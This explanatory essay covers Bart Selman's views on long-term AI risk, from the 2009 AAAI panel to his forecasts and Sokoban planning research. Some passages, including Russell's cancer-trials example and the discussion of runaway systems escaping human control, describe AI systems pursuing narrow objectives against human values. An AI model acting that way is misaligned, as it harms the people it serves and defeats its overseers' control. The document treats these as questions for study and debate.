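# Bart Selman on long-term AI risk and AI safety

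## Selman's work and the AAAI panel of 2008–09

Bart Selman is a computer scientist at Cornell University who works on getting computers to reason. He has spoken and written about the long-term risks of artificial intelligence since 2008. In 2009 he co-chaired a panel of AI researchers that saw little reason for alarm. In 2023 he signed a call to pause the training of the largest AI models. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society in the field, lists him as its president from 2020 to 2022.

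Selman studied physics at Delft, earned his doctorate in computer science at Toronto in 1991, and worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories before joining Cornell. He holds the Joseph C. Ford chair of engineering and computer science there, according to the Carnegie Council's *Bart Selman*. Much of his work concerns satisfiability problems, in which the task is to find a setting of true-or-false variables that meets every condition on a list. Three hundred variables allow more settings than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no program can try them all. WalkSAT, a method that Selman helped to develop in the 1990s, starts from a random setting, picks a condition that fails, flips one of its variables and repeats. The choice of variable is partly random so that the search does not get stuck. Engineers use satisfiability solvers to verify that hardware and software work correctly and that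 communication protocols are safe, as AAAI (2025) noted in a report on the future of AI research.

He also works on planning, the branch of AI in which a program finds a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Bart Selman on the Promises and Perils of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he described how his group had turned to reinforcement learning for planning. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, with a numerical reward for success. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded in 2014, campaigns and funds research on large-scale risks, above all from AI.

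The debate about long-term AI risk uses several specialized terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, rather than at a single task such as chess. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people, though it is disputed whether it would do so at everything or only in some domains. The statistician I. J. Good described one route to superintelligence, the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems, which design still better ones, so progress accelerates. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil wrote of a "singularity", the upheaval that might follow. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Value alignment, or alignment, is the problem of making an AI system pursue its goals in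 ways that fit human values. Selman told the Future of Life Institute that he likes the term because it makes the difficulty clear. A system trained for one objective will get good at it, but may violate basic human values in the process.

### The panel and its interim report

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, set up the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures in 2008, while he was the society's president, and chaired it with Selman. AAAI gave it a broad charge. Members were to consider when AI might reach or pass human abilities, respond to the fear that people could lose control of intelligent machines, and judge whether research needed guidelines or the machines needed constraints on their behaviour. The society's list has twenty-five names, the two chairs included, among them Andrew Ng and Tom Mitchell from machine learning, the roboticist Sebastian Thrun and the cognitive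 scientist Margaret Boden. (Selman, speaking from memory in 2021, put the group at 30 or 40.)

The panel members talked by email and phone for several months, then met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. On 15 July the two chairs and six other members held an hour-long public session in Pasadena at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), which announced it in *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). Horvitz and Selman summarised the findings that August in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). As chairs, they were reporting the group's views, so the summary is weak evidence of Selman's own.

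David McAllester, then the head of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, led the subgroup on pace, concerns and control. Its members reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion and attempts to give autonomous systems formal rules of conduct, an idea that goes back to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. They thought that the public, novelists and futurists focused on utopia or catastrophe and overlooked the wide range of problems in between that come with using AI. The panel as a whole was sceptical of an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. McAllester's subgroup suggested telling people outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and focusing on shorter-term challenges that people could act on.

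As well as offering reassurance, the panellists broadly agreed that it would be valuable to study how to understand and verify the range of behaviours of complex computational systems, to minimise surprises. Verification means establishing that a system stays within stated limits in every situation it might meet, and it is closely related to Selman's own work on satisfiability. Some members also wanted a sharper definition of "intelligence explosion", with separate classes for the different kinds of self-accelerating system. They thought such technical work would help to show how likely each kind was and what dangers it carried.

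Milind Tambe's subgroup looked at nearer-term problems. It wanted more research on using AI to protect privacy, and on machines that can pass control back and forth with people and explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties. Its most pointed warning was about crime. Horvitz and Selman could imagine malware that learned about a person or an organisation over a long period and then did serious, well-hidden damage, though they knew of no case so far. The panel wanted work on defences, such as cryptography and intrusion detection, to start before there was any evidence of such attacks.

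A subgroup led by David Waltz, a computer scientist at Columbia, examined ethics and law. Its members asked who is liable when an autonomous system that advises on medical treatment or helps aim weapons causes harm that nobody foresaw. They also discussed machines that seem to care about people but feel nothing, and recommended bringing in ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars.

### Why the panel was calm

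There were serious reasons for calm about AI in 2009. Horvitz and Selman reported that AI scientists openly called the field's progress somewhat disappointing, given the hopes of earlier decades. Even a critic of the panel, the AI researcher Itamar Arel, granted a few years later that human-level machine intelligence had still not been achieved. Researchers who wanted to study how an advanced system might escape control had no such system to examine and no agreed account of what one would look like.

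Meanwhile, nearer problems such as liability, privacy and criminal use were getting too little attention, though they could all arise with software far less capable than a person. Undue fear could also do harm, and Horvitz himself made the strongest case for this in a memo on a later project, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014). He argued that people were dying because AI methods that already worked were being adopted slowly, above all in healthcare, and that such missed opportunities would probably continue to outweigh the concerns some people had voiced. He also asked whether premature anxiety about loss of control might slow or stop research that would benefit people. If the radical outcomes were in fact remote, a panel that dwelt on them would have done harm.

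The choice of Asilomar invited comparison with a more famous meeting there in 1975, when molecular biologists gathered to decide how to handle recombinant DNA, the new ability to modify genetic material. Horvitz and Selman liked the symbolism of scientists taking responsibility for their own field, and they hoped to write something as crisp and readable as the biologists' report. They said the similarities ended there, because the biologists faced fast-moving developments and met during a moratorium on the research, while AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress".

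About five years later, in the lecture slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman drew the contrast differently. The DNA experiments had put researchers and the population at immediate risk, and physical containment and a ban on certain experiments did much to reduce that risk. He saw no comparable way to control AI. Researchers might agree to ban one application, such as autonomous lethal drones, but face recognition already existed, and driverless cars and trading systems need autonomy as much as a weapon does. Unlike the 2009 contrast, which depended on slow progress, this one holds however fast AI advances, and by the time of the slides Selman thought progress was accelerating dramatically. The later contrast is also more worrying, because it implies that even if AI researchers came to feel the biologists' urgency, they would still lack the biologists' remedy.

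### The objections

In the interim report, the panel recommended that scientists share the rationale for their comfort, but Horvitz and Selman never set that rationale out. They came closest with the remark about disappointing progress, which they made to explain why 2009 was unlike 1975. An online commenter who looked for a justification in 2010 could find none in print. A final report might have supplied one, but no final report seems to have appeared. The chairs described their report as interim in 2009, the 2012 reprint has the same notice, and AAAI's page on the panel offers only the chairs' report and the slides from Pasadena.

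The members were also less united than the phrase "overall skepticism" suggests. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in *The Singularity* (2009), a blog post from that July, passed on a conversation with McAllester, whose own subgroup had proposed reassuring the public. McAllester thought that computers would definitely outthink people one day and that it could happen in the next couple of decades. He expected two milestones: computers that people can easily converse with, and then a chain reaction in which a computer turns itself into a better computer, over and over. (Fortnow disagreed, and thought human self-awareness and reasoning out of any machine's reach.)

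Seven years later, in the slide presentation *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2016) wrote that the panel's findings included "differences" over the rise of superintelligence and a warning to be ready for a jump in the competence of machine learning. Neither point is in the interim report. Hindsight may have influenced the slides, since machine learning had become much more competent by 2016. McAllester's remarks are harder to discount because he made them within weeks of the report. He chaired the subgroup and expected a radical outcome, which the public might have wanted to know, since it was about to hear that such outcomes were unlikely.

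Wallach and Allen (2009), in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, pointed out that nobody from machine ethics, the study of how to build moral considerations into machines, had attended. So most of the people judging the dangers of AI also built it. They knew best what the systems could do, but they also had some reason to find them harmless.

Bill Hibbard criticized the panel's decision to reassure. In *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, Hibbard (2010) argued that machines much more intelligent than people would probably exist within the lifetimes of children already born, because minds have a physical basis and technology can eventually do whatever is physically possible. This reasoning supports the claim that such machines can exist, but not his estimate of when. He partly agreed with the panel about control, allowing that people might not need to fear losing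 it, but he worried about whom the machines would serve. He foresaw mass unemployment and robot armies in the service of dictators. He also feared a society in which the rich could buy greater intelligence and use it to gain more wealth, so that nobody born poor could ever rise. His objection is sound because the panel had treated loss of control as the main long-term danger to assess, and the dangers he described would remain even if people kept control.

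The book *Singularity Hypotheses* reprinted the chairs' text in 2012 as *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, followed by two comments. In one, Vinge, the writer most closely tied to the idea of a singularity, mostly agreed with the panel. He considered better collaboration between people and machines the most important measure for a good outcome, and he thought lone appeals were unnecessary because more and more people would join the effort over time.

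Arel sharply criticized the interim report, which he thought reflected the disappointment of researchers who had waited decades for a breakthrough and had come to equate AI with the narrow systems they had. He wrote that a breakthrough might still come in the not so distant future, and gave deep machine learning, which stacks many layers of processing, as a promising new approach. He wanted researchers to assume that human-level AI was plausible and ask how long people would have before they could no longer control its course. He warned that dismissing such scenarios might prove a historical mistake. His criticism exposed a weakness in the panel's case, since a slow record is good evidence about the next year only if progress is steady rather than coming in jumps. Deep learning did later advance in a jump, though Arel had expected neuroscience to lead the way.

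In 2021 Selman defended the panel's timing, telling the Future of Life Institute that the group had broadly agreed it was almost too early to worry about value alignment and the risks of AI. In his view the worry "was premature at the time" because AI was still a very academic discipline, but it had been good for people to meet and discuss what could happen. This is a fair judgement about where researchers should have put their effort in 2009, and the panel did ask for work on verification. It is a weaker defence of the panel's wish to tell the public that radical outcomes were improbable. Calling a worry premature is a claim about timing, and slow progress up to 2009 could not show that those outcomes were improbable. The panel had also asked for defences against AI-driven crime before there was any evidence, but it did not apply the same caution to its advice on what to tell people about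 loss of control.

### What came of the panel

The panel's most lasting result was another study. Horvitz felt that one group in one setting could not deal with the questions the panel had raised, so early in 2014 he proposed a hundred-year programme to Stanford, with a new expert panel every five years. Stanford accepted that June. In his framing memo, Horvitz kept loss of control on the list of topics and wrote that research might show either that the outcomes people feared were infeasible or how to make them less likely.

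*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the first report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, kept much of the AAAI panel's tone. Its seventeen panellists found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. They knew of no machine with long-term goals of its own and did not expect one soon. Five of them, including the chair, Peter Stone, had served on the AAAI panel. Selman was not among the seventeen, and by then he had moved away from the 2009 consensus.

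He and Horvitz served together again, with five other members of the 2008–09 panel, on the AAAI presidential panel that reported in March 2025. This time the report had a chapter on AGI and another on ethics and safety. Francesca Rossi, AAAI's president, wrote in the introduction that ethics and safety had become central themes at all the major AI conferences.

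## How capable he expects AI to become, and why he changed his mind

Selman presented the slides *Intelligence Explosion* on 4 January 2015, at an FLI conference in Puerto Rico that he had helped to plan. According to the programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), he shared a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk. The 2009 panel had doubted that an intelligence explosion was coming. Selman now reported that a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, and explained why.

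He was describing his colleagues' change of mind, but he evidently shared it. In 2021 he told the Future of Life Institute that once-academic questions were now very real. He gave part of the credit to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the institute, for pressing the concerns. He attributed the rest of the change to AI systems starting to work.

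### Why progress sped up

His main reason was that machine perception had begun to work after more than fifty years. AI researchers already had programs for reasoning, search and planning, but these programs had to be given a description of the world. A planner could work out how a robot should fetch a cup if it had the positions of the cup, the table and the door, but robots could not get those positions by looking. Selman's example was Stanley, Sebastian Thrun's driverless car of 2005, which Selman described as driving around "blind". Once programs could turn sights and sounds into usable descriptions, researchers could use decades of older methods, so one advance sped up much of the field.

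RoboBrain, a project of the roboticist Ashutosh Saxena, showed what this made possible. It aimed to build a large shared store of knowledge for robots that help people at home. A robot learned to recognise human activities from video, anticipated what a person would do next, and used existing planning methods to put together sequences of hundreds of actions.

Deep learning drove the improvement in perception. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but worked well only with several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. Selman took this as evidence for the roboticist Hans Moravec's view that the main obstacle to machine intelligence was inadequate hardware. It is only partial evidence, since data mattered too. Selman added that nobody had predicted the advance and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks.

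The last change was commercial. Google, Facebook and Baidu were investing in AI on an unprecedented scale, and companies had assigned whole engineering teams to single systems, as IBM did with its question-answering program Watson. Large numbers of people online were also supplying data from which machines could learn how humans categorise the world.

These are good reasons to expect faster progress, but none of them involves AI systems designing better AI systems, which an intelligence explosion requires. Selman had therefore not yet answered the question in his title.

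He guessed that the next big step would come from combining perception, learning, inference and planning in one system. He was less sure about language and common sense. In one of his examples, a large ball crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam", and a reader has to know that Styrofoam is flimsy to see that "it" means the table. Language models now handle such sentences easily, so the largest advance of the next decade came in an area he had listed as an unknown.

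Selman has kept to the idea of integration ever since. In his 2022 address as AAAI president, he spoke of a reunification of the field (Lucy Smith, *Bart Selman's presidential address at #AAAI2022*, AIhub, 2022). Three years later, in a panel discussion, he still called the "reintegration" of AI's subfields an exciting trend (Griffin, *AI's Path Forward*, 2025). Many colleagues also doubt that learning alone will be enough. In a survey for AAAI's 2025 report, 61.8% of the researchers who answered the question thought that at least half of any system that reasons at human level would have to consist of symbolic methods, the explicit rules and logic of older AI.

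### Could progress run away?

Selman took up the missing part of the argument in a small research project. Musk had given FLI $10 million for work on AI safety, according to the ethicist Wendell Wallach in the Carnegie Council's *Control and Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), and in 2015 FLI recommended a grant of $24,950 for Selman. In his proposal, which is on FLI's grant page *Scaling-up AI Systems* (2023), Selman asked whether progress would accelerate further once AI reached human level and, if so, how quickly "super-human" systems would follow. He planned to use computational complexity theory, which studies how the number of steps a task requires grows with the size of the task.

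An example, which is not Selman's, shows why the theory might matter. A problem with n yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ possible combinations, so every extra variable doubles the work for a program that tries them all. A computer that checks a billion combinations a second can handle 30 variables in about a second, because 2³⁰ is roughly a billion. A computer a thousand times faster can handle only 40 in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is roughly a thousand. If making AI more intelligent were like this, each generation of machines could be much faster than the last but only slightly more capable, and an intelligence explosion would stall.

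Selman's own figures suggest that progress need not be so slow. He told Creighton (2018), in *Machine Reasoning and the Rise of Artificial General Intelligences*, that the best reasoning programs of about 25 years earlier could combine 200 or 300 facts to deduce something new, while current ones could combine millions, which is a doubling roughly every two years. If programs had kept trying every combination, computers doubling in speed at that rate would have added only about a dozen variables over those 25 years, so most of the gain must have come from better methods.

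In their 2017 slides, *Scaling-up AI Systems*, Selman, Gomes and Williams explained why better methods can help so much by pointing to earlier work on "backdoor variables". A reasoning problem may have millions of variables, but often a few dozen control the rest, and once a program has settled those, the remaining problem becomes easy. With thirty backdoor variables, a program would face at most about a billion cases, however many other variables there were. The doubling in the illustration describes a search with no structure to exploit, but many real problems have plenty of structure.

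Using complexity theory to forecast superintelligence raises another problem. Selman and colleagues ranked tasks by difficulty, with sorting near the bottom, satisfiability higher, planning higher still and games like Go at the top. Yet DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players in 2016. A high rank means that perfect play soon becomes impractical as the board grows, but AlphaGo only had to play better than a person. A limit on perfect solutions is therefore weak evidence about how far machines can get ahead of people, the question Selman had set out to answer.

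By 2017 the project had turned to the question of whether people could understand what superintelligent machines do. Selman, Gomes and Williams were hopeful, because a machine could explain a huge piece of reasoning by listing its backdoor variables. As a test they chose a 2014 computer proof about sequences of +1s and −1s in which the running total never goes above 2 or below −2, whether one counts every term, every second term, every third, and so on. Such a sequence can have 1,160 terms but not 1,161. The proof that 1,161 is impossible filled 8 gigabytes, and the three researchers conjectured that a version people could follow probably existed. The mathematician Terence Tao had already proved in 2015, by an argument that people can read, that no such sequence can go on forever, whatever limit is set on the totals, but his proof does not give the exact cut-off of 1,161.

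The project seems to have published no paper. *AI Researcher Bart Selman*, an FLI profile (Kumar, 2016), lists workshops under the grant but no publications. Selman's later papers on planning list other funders. *Solving Hard AI Planning Instances Using Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Gomes and Selman, 2020) acknowledges support from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, the National Science Foundation and the US military, and *A Novel Automated Curriculum Strategy to Solve Hard Sokoban Planning Instances* (2021) has similar acknowledgements. The grant was small, and the question of how fast AI might pass human level remained open.

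### "Non-human" intelligence

Selman doubts that machines will pass people at everything at once. He gave a talk called "Non-Human Intelligence" on 3 June 2016, according to the schedule of the *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)* of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that works on keeping very capable AI safe. By non-human intelligence he meant programs for reasoning and planning. In an excerpt in MIRI's *CSRBAI talks on robustness and error-tolerance* (2016), he said these programs had advanced quickly without much notice because people used them mainly to verify software, write programs and automate mathematics. He expected the advances to contribute to the rest of AI soon.

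Two years later he told Creighton that a machine could take billions of reasoning steps, which no human can do, but that machines were "not there yet" in the ordinary reasoning that people find easy. For example, a person who sees someone cycling down a street in football kit guesses that the cyclist plays football, but Selman thought the AI of 2018 would probably miss the connection. Because the strengths of machines and people differed, he found it hard to make a blanket statement about when machines would overtake people.

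He still considered AGI almost inevitable. In 2021 he told the Future of Life Institute that developers would build specialised abilities in nearly every area and then merge them, first a few at a time and eventually a thousand, until the result was general. His one reservation was that some aspect of thought might be impossible to model, but he considered this unlikely. Artificial neurons are much simpler than real ones, and many people had thought them too simple to reproduce what a brain does. The success of artificial neurons persuaded him that the simplification was acceptable. He had also learned never to say that deep learning could not do something, because such claims had repeatedly proved wrong within a few years.

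In the same interview he said he was not convinced that anything could surpass human intelligence in every respect. He compared superintelligence to a dinner guest who is brilliant on some subjects and ordinary on the rest. He thought it would be far ahead in mathematics, science and games, but he was not sure that it would have anything superintelligent to say about income inequality, or that a superintelligent politician would win every debate.

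The interviewer, Lucas Perry, objected that a superintelligence might be able to emulate perhaps 10,000 human minds inside its own. Human intelligence would be a subset of the machine's, so the machine should be better at everything. Selman agreed that it would "run circles around" any human on many specific tasks. But he said someone would have to ask it the right questions, and inequality might be just as hard for the machine as for people. Perry suggested the difference was that games have a fixed goal, while in politics people dispute what the goal should be. Selman replied that people disagree deeply about values, and he saw no superintelligent position on them.

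His reply holds for only part of the problem. More intelligence may not settle people's disagreement about how much inequality is fair. But they also disagree about what a tax or a minimum wage would do, and 10,000 tireless economists would surely learn more about that than today's economists can. Selman also undercut his reply with other remarks. Earlier in the conversation he had said that people reduce policy to one or two considerations when there may be ten or twenty, and that AI could help them find better trade-offs. Later he hoped that a superintelligence might model everybody's mind and bring people to agree on ethical questions, and a machine able to do that would also be useful on inequality.

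Russell took the opposite view when he and Selman appeared together at the Carnegie Council in 2018. He argued that people would, by definition, lose to a superintelligence in the real world, just as they now lose to computers at chess. This is partly a dispute about definitions. Russell reserves the word "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms people at making decisions in the real world, while Selman also applies it to a system that does so only in certain fields. The dispute matters less for safety than it seems, because a system could defeat people without being better than them at everything. It could do so by being better at planning and at breaking into computer networks, even if its views on inequality were mediocre.

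### His forecasts and the AI of late 2026

Selman has made several forecasts with dates and one without. The forecast about a young adult's knowledge comes from a July 2018 interview, although an FLI profile dated September 2016 now includes it.

| Made in | Forecast | Due | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Human-level AI on a range of cognitive tasks, which he gave as the consensus of researchers | 2025–2035 | Future of Life Institute |
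| 2018 | Machines still "very much lacking in understanding" | 2028 | Creighton |
| 2018 | Machines with the knowledge of a young adult | 2038–2048 | Creighton |
| 2021 | AGI | 2041–2046 | Future of Life Institute |
| 2022 | General mathematical discovery, perhaps by scaling up his planning methods 100 to 1,000 times | No date, but "still far" | AIhub |

Selman became more worried about AI, but he did not predict AGI any sooner. In 2015 he reported a consensus that AI would reach a level short of AGI by 2035 at the latest. In 2021 his own estimate for AGI was the 2040s. He also said that year that nobody could be certain of the date and that it might not matter much, because problems of safety and alignment had already begun.

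The forecasts from 2018 now look much too cautious. Leading language models answer difficult questions in law, medicine and physics, and write working software. Such systems are hard to describe as very much lacking in understanding. In most subjects they know far more than a young adult, at least twelve years before Selman's earliest date.

Mathematical discovery also came sooner than he expected and by a different route, through language models rather than a larger puzzle-solving planner. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write programs and repeatedly improve the ones that score best. It found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one in eleven-dimensional space, one more than the previous record. Selman was more accurate in 2016, when he expected formal reasoning tools to feed back into AI. Another DeepMind system, AlphaProof, learned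 to prove theorems by trial and error, using the proof checker Lean to check which attempts were correct.

AlphaEvolve's results bear on Selman's idea of non-human intelligence because mathematicians can read and check the programs it writes. In 2021 he had described machine mathematics as very different from ours, with proofs of a billion steps and truths beyond the human brain. Humans can in fact understand at least some machine mathematics, which fits the more hopeful conjecture that Selman, Gomes and Williams made in 2017.

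It is too early to judge his forecast for AGI. *Insights from the Frontier* (Kinas, 2026), a review of interviews with AI leaders that January, listed long-horizon planning, Selman's own field, among the abilities missing from current systems. But Selman's forecasts from 2018 were too cautious, and this one may be too.

Selman was right that AI's abilities would be uneven, though the weak spots are not always where he expected them. Language models that can solve hard problems also give confident but false answers when they lack the correct one. According to AAAI's 2025 report, factual accuracy is arguably the biggest area of AI research, and most scientists are pessimistic about solving the problem soon. In 2021, Selman wondered whether developers would fill the gaps in AI systems' knowledge. They have filled some, including those shown by the common-sense puzzles he listed in 2015, so today's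 unevenness is weak evidence that a superintelligence would be uneven too.

Selman also connects knowing what one does not know with consciousness. In 2019 he joined a panel called "Would we prefer AGI to be conscious?" at the Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AGI 2019* conference. In the 2021 interview he said that an intelligent system has to keep track of what it knows, what it does not know and what others know, and that he expects some form of consciousness to emerge from that reflection. The philosopher Schneider (2019), in *The Future of the Mind*, called it a misunderstanding to assume that sophisticated AI will inevitably be conscious. Perry raised a similar doubt, suggesting that a being might have experiences without any model of itself. Selman conceded that one could exist without the other, though it would surprise him. His guess was that consciousness is a form of computation,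 but he said this had yet to be demonstrated.

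## What he thinks can go wrong, and the safeguards he proposes

Selman ranks the dangers of AI mainly by how soon he expects them. In 2021 he told the Future of Life Institute that the biggest short-term risk was a wider income gap. AI amplifies what an organisation can already do, so the companies with the best systems and the most data could increase their lead over everyone else. He gave the example of trading firms, where a program that weighs a thousand indicators at once can make a few people very rich. His other short-term risks included cyberattacks on infrastructure, convincing fake videos and autonomous weapons.

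He thought existential risk was real too, in the form of "runaway intelligence systems not properly controlled", but could not say how near it was. He expected cyberattacks to come sooner and to take up most of people's attention. Four years earlier, when Conn (2017) asked him about catastrophic risks in *Bart Selman Interview*, he was "quite certain" that the risk was not zero. He said that even a small probability was reason to take it seriously because the harm could be very great, but that only part of the field needed to work on it.

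The argument multiplies the size of a harm by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, far more than from most risks governments spend money on. The argument is weak without some evidence that the probability is not negligible, because anyone can imagine a disaster big enough to outweigh a tiny probability. Selman's version is easier to accept than most because he asks for so little. Russell made a similar case at a workshop Selman co-chaired, asking whether people would not want to start on safety even if superintelligence had only a 10% chance of arriving within fifty years. *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of AI and Robotics*, by Wallach, Gomes and colleagues, reports that everyone there agreed not to dismiss the possibility but did not settle how much money it deserved.

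Selman also warned Conn about "dumb AI". Banks, courts and trading firms were handing decisions to systems with no common sense, and people assumed the systems understood more than they did. For example, a pedestrian may expect a driverless car to brake at the last moment, as a human driver would, even though its cameras have not detected anyone in the road. He thought this risk would go away as machines got smarter, but his own research soon gave him a reason to doubt that.

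### The box-pushing puzzle

Selman thinks the alignment problem comes from the habit of training a system on one measurable objective, such as a test score, which doesn't protect anything else people value. Russell gave an extreme example at the Carnegie Council in 2018, saying that a machine told to cure cancer as quickly as possible might give everyone tumours so that it could run more medical trials at once. Selman's own example was Sokoban, a puzzle he had used in his research on planning.

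In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box stands on a goal square. The player cannot pull, so a few wrong pushes can make the puzzle impossible to finish. The game is hard for reinforcement learning because a program gets no reward until it finds a complete solution, and random pushing will never produce a correct sequence of 200 pushes. Chess programs can learn by playing against copies of themselves, since even two terrible players produce wins and losses, but a puzzle has no opponent.

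In *Solving Hard AI Planning Instances Using Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Feng, Gomes and Selman got around this by turning each hard puzzle into many easy ones. They kept the walls but only two boxes and two goal squares, picked at random. A 16-box puzzle has 120 pairs of boxes and 120 pairs of goals, which makes 14,400 two-box puzzles. A neural network rated the possible pushes and estimated how many pushes remained. A search program used these ratings to explore 1,600 lines of play before each push. Even with an untrained network, the search solved some two-box puzzles, and the researchers trained the network on those solutions. When the success rate stopped improving, they added another box.

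They tried the method on six puzzles that four leading Sokoban programs had failed to solve. It solved four, taking between 9 and 24 hours on each. Sokolution, a specialised Sokoban program, solved one within 24 hours, and a general planning program solved none. The comparison was not quite even, because the learning method also used five graphics processors. Some solutions took more than two hundred pushes, and almost any departure from them would have made the puzzle unsolvable.

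The following year, in *A Novel Automated Curriculum Strategy to Solve Hard Sokoban Planning Instances*, the same researchers let the program choose its own exercises. It kept a running score for each exercise, from 0 for constant failure to 1 for constant success. It favoured exercises whose latest result differed most from that score, those at the edge of its ability. The researchers tested it on 225 puzzles that the specialised programs had not solved in ten minutes each. A version close to the 2020 method solved 30. The new version, with other improvements and 3,137 easier puzzles for practice, solved 179, or 80%. For one puzzle with a 210-push solution, the researchers estimated that Sokolution would need 682 days.

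Both methods depended on someone knowing how to make a hard puzzle easier, which is not obvious in every field. In *Graph Value Iteration*, Feng, Gomes and Selman (2022) therefore had the program learn from failed searches as well. Without the small puzzles, the earlier method had solved none of the hardest puzzles, even with thousands of others to practise on, whereas the new method solved 13 of them.

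In the 2021 interview, Selman drew a lesson for alignment from the program. He said it had solved puzzles of 1,500 to 2,000 steps but had no general idea of a corner. A human player learns within a minute that a box pushed into a corner can never come out. The network avoided a particular corner only if it had encountered a box stuck there during training, and otherwise it would push one in. His students doubted this until they saw it happen in their experiments.

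The papers from 2020 and 2021 support only part of this story. They report solutions of several hundred pushes, not 1,500. Selman may have been thinking of the program's limit of 2,000 pushes, or including the player's steps between pushes, which the papers don't count. Neither paper describes an experiment on corners. The 2020 paper even gives the danger of corners as an example of knowledge a program can learn from one puzzle and apply to others, and claims the method finds such knowledge efficiently.

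Other results in the 2020 paper make the story more plausible. With three boxes or fewer, the program had to see nearly every possible position before it was ready to move on, so at that stage it was learning case by case, much as Selman described. Its estimates were good for positions like those in its training and worse when the researchers scattered the boxes at random. It also got worse at easy puzzles as it mastered harder ones. The researchers contrasted this with a chess grandmaster, who does not start losing to beginners. The papers document surprising gaps in a very strong program, but the only source for the gap about corners is Selman himself.

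Ignorance of corners is also a doubtful example of misalignment. The program's objective was the same as its designers', to get every box onto a goal square, and a box in the wrong corner prevents that. The program lacked knowledge, which more practice would probably supply. Perry, the interviewer, suggested imagining that people found it morally abhorrent to push a box into a corner, and Selman agreed that this would illustrate the problem. But in that case, teaching the program about corners would not help unless its objective also penalised pushing boxes into them. More practice could even make things worse by making the program better at solving puzzles in the abhorrent way. The story is better evidence for another of Selman's points, that a system can pass every test without having learned what its designers assume it has. The same difficulty arises when people test a system to check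 its values.

### Social media and translation

His second example, social media, fits his definition better, because the systems achieve their objective, which is time spent online. He described simple algorithms that show a video to a sample of users and, if those users watch it, show it to more people. He blamed this objective for spreading false news and for sorting people into groups that believe different facts. Few people noticed at first, because nobody could see anyone else's feed. He did not expect an AI researcher to fix the problem with a better algorithm, since the companies make money from the current objective. He called it an alignment problem between companies and society.

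The evidence that the algorithms themselves divide people is weaker than Selman implied. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues reported giving some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, so the ranking does serve its objective, but after three months they were no less polarised. Three months may be too short to undo years of effects, and changing a few users' feeds cannot show what the ranking does to a whole society.

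His third example was machine translation systems, which he said produced good French or Chinese "without actually understanding". He expected researchers to object that a network must understand something about the text, but predicted they would find that it understood "next to nothing" and had instead learned a very clever way to turn one string of words into another.

Researchers have since looked inside such networks and found evidence against his view. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) asked a language model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same parts of the network were active each time. One part represented smallness and another the idea of an opposite, while separate parts chose the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the part for "small" with one for "hot", the model gave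 the word for "cold" in whichever language they had used. A system that only converted strings would not need a representation of smallness that is independent of language.

The experiment tested a general language model, while Selman had dedicated translation systems in mind in 2021. Anthropic's researchers also found that a smaller model shared less of its internal processing between languages, so he may have been closer to the truth about 2021 systems. But his prediction about what research would uncover was wrong for today's leading models.

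### Whose values?

Selman calls himself a big supporter of alignment research, but he told the Future of Life Institute that some alignment researchers sometimes "gloss over" the question of whether people have common values. In his view, they write as if the work would be finished once the right values were in the machine, when even people in one country do not share the same values.

Russell had given the best reply three years earlier, in a project that Selman helped to run. Wendell Wallach proposed it to FLI with Russell and Selman, and the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute in New York State, hosted it. Kumar reported in *AI Researcher Wendell Wallach* (2016) that FLI recommended $180,000 for three workshops. Selman, Russell, Wallach and the lawyer Gary Marchant co-chaired the workshops, which took place in April 2016, autumn 2016 and spring 2018. The co-chairs wanted AI researchers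 to meet people who had worked for years on machine ethics, engineering failures and law; the two groups were often unaware of each other. Wallach told Kumar that the philosophers tended to exaggerate the difficulty of giving machines values, while the computer scientists tended to underestimate it.

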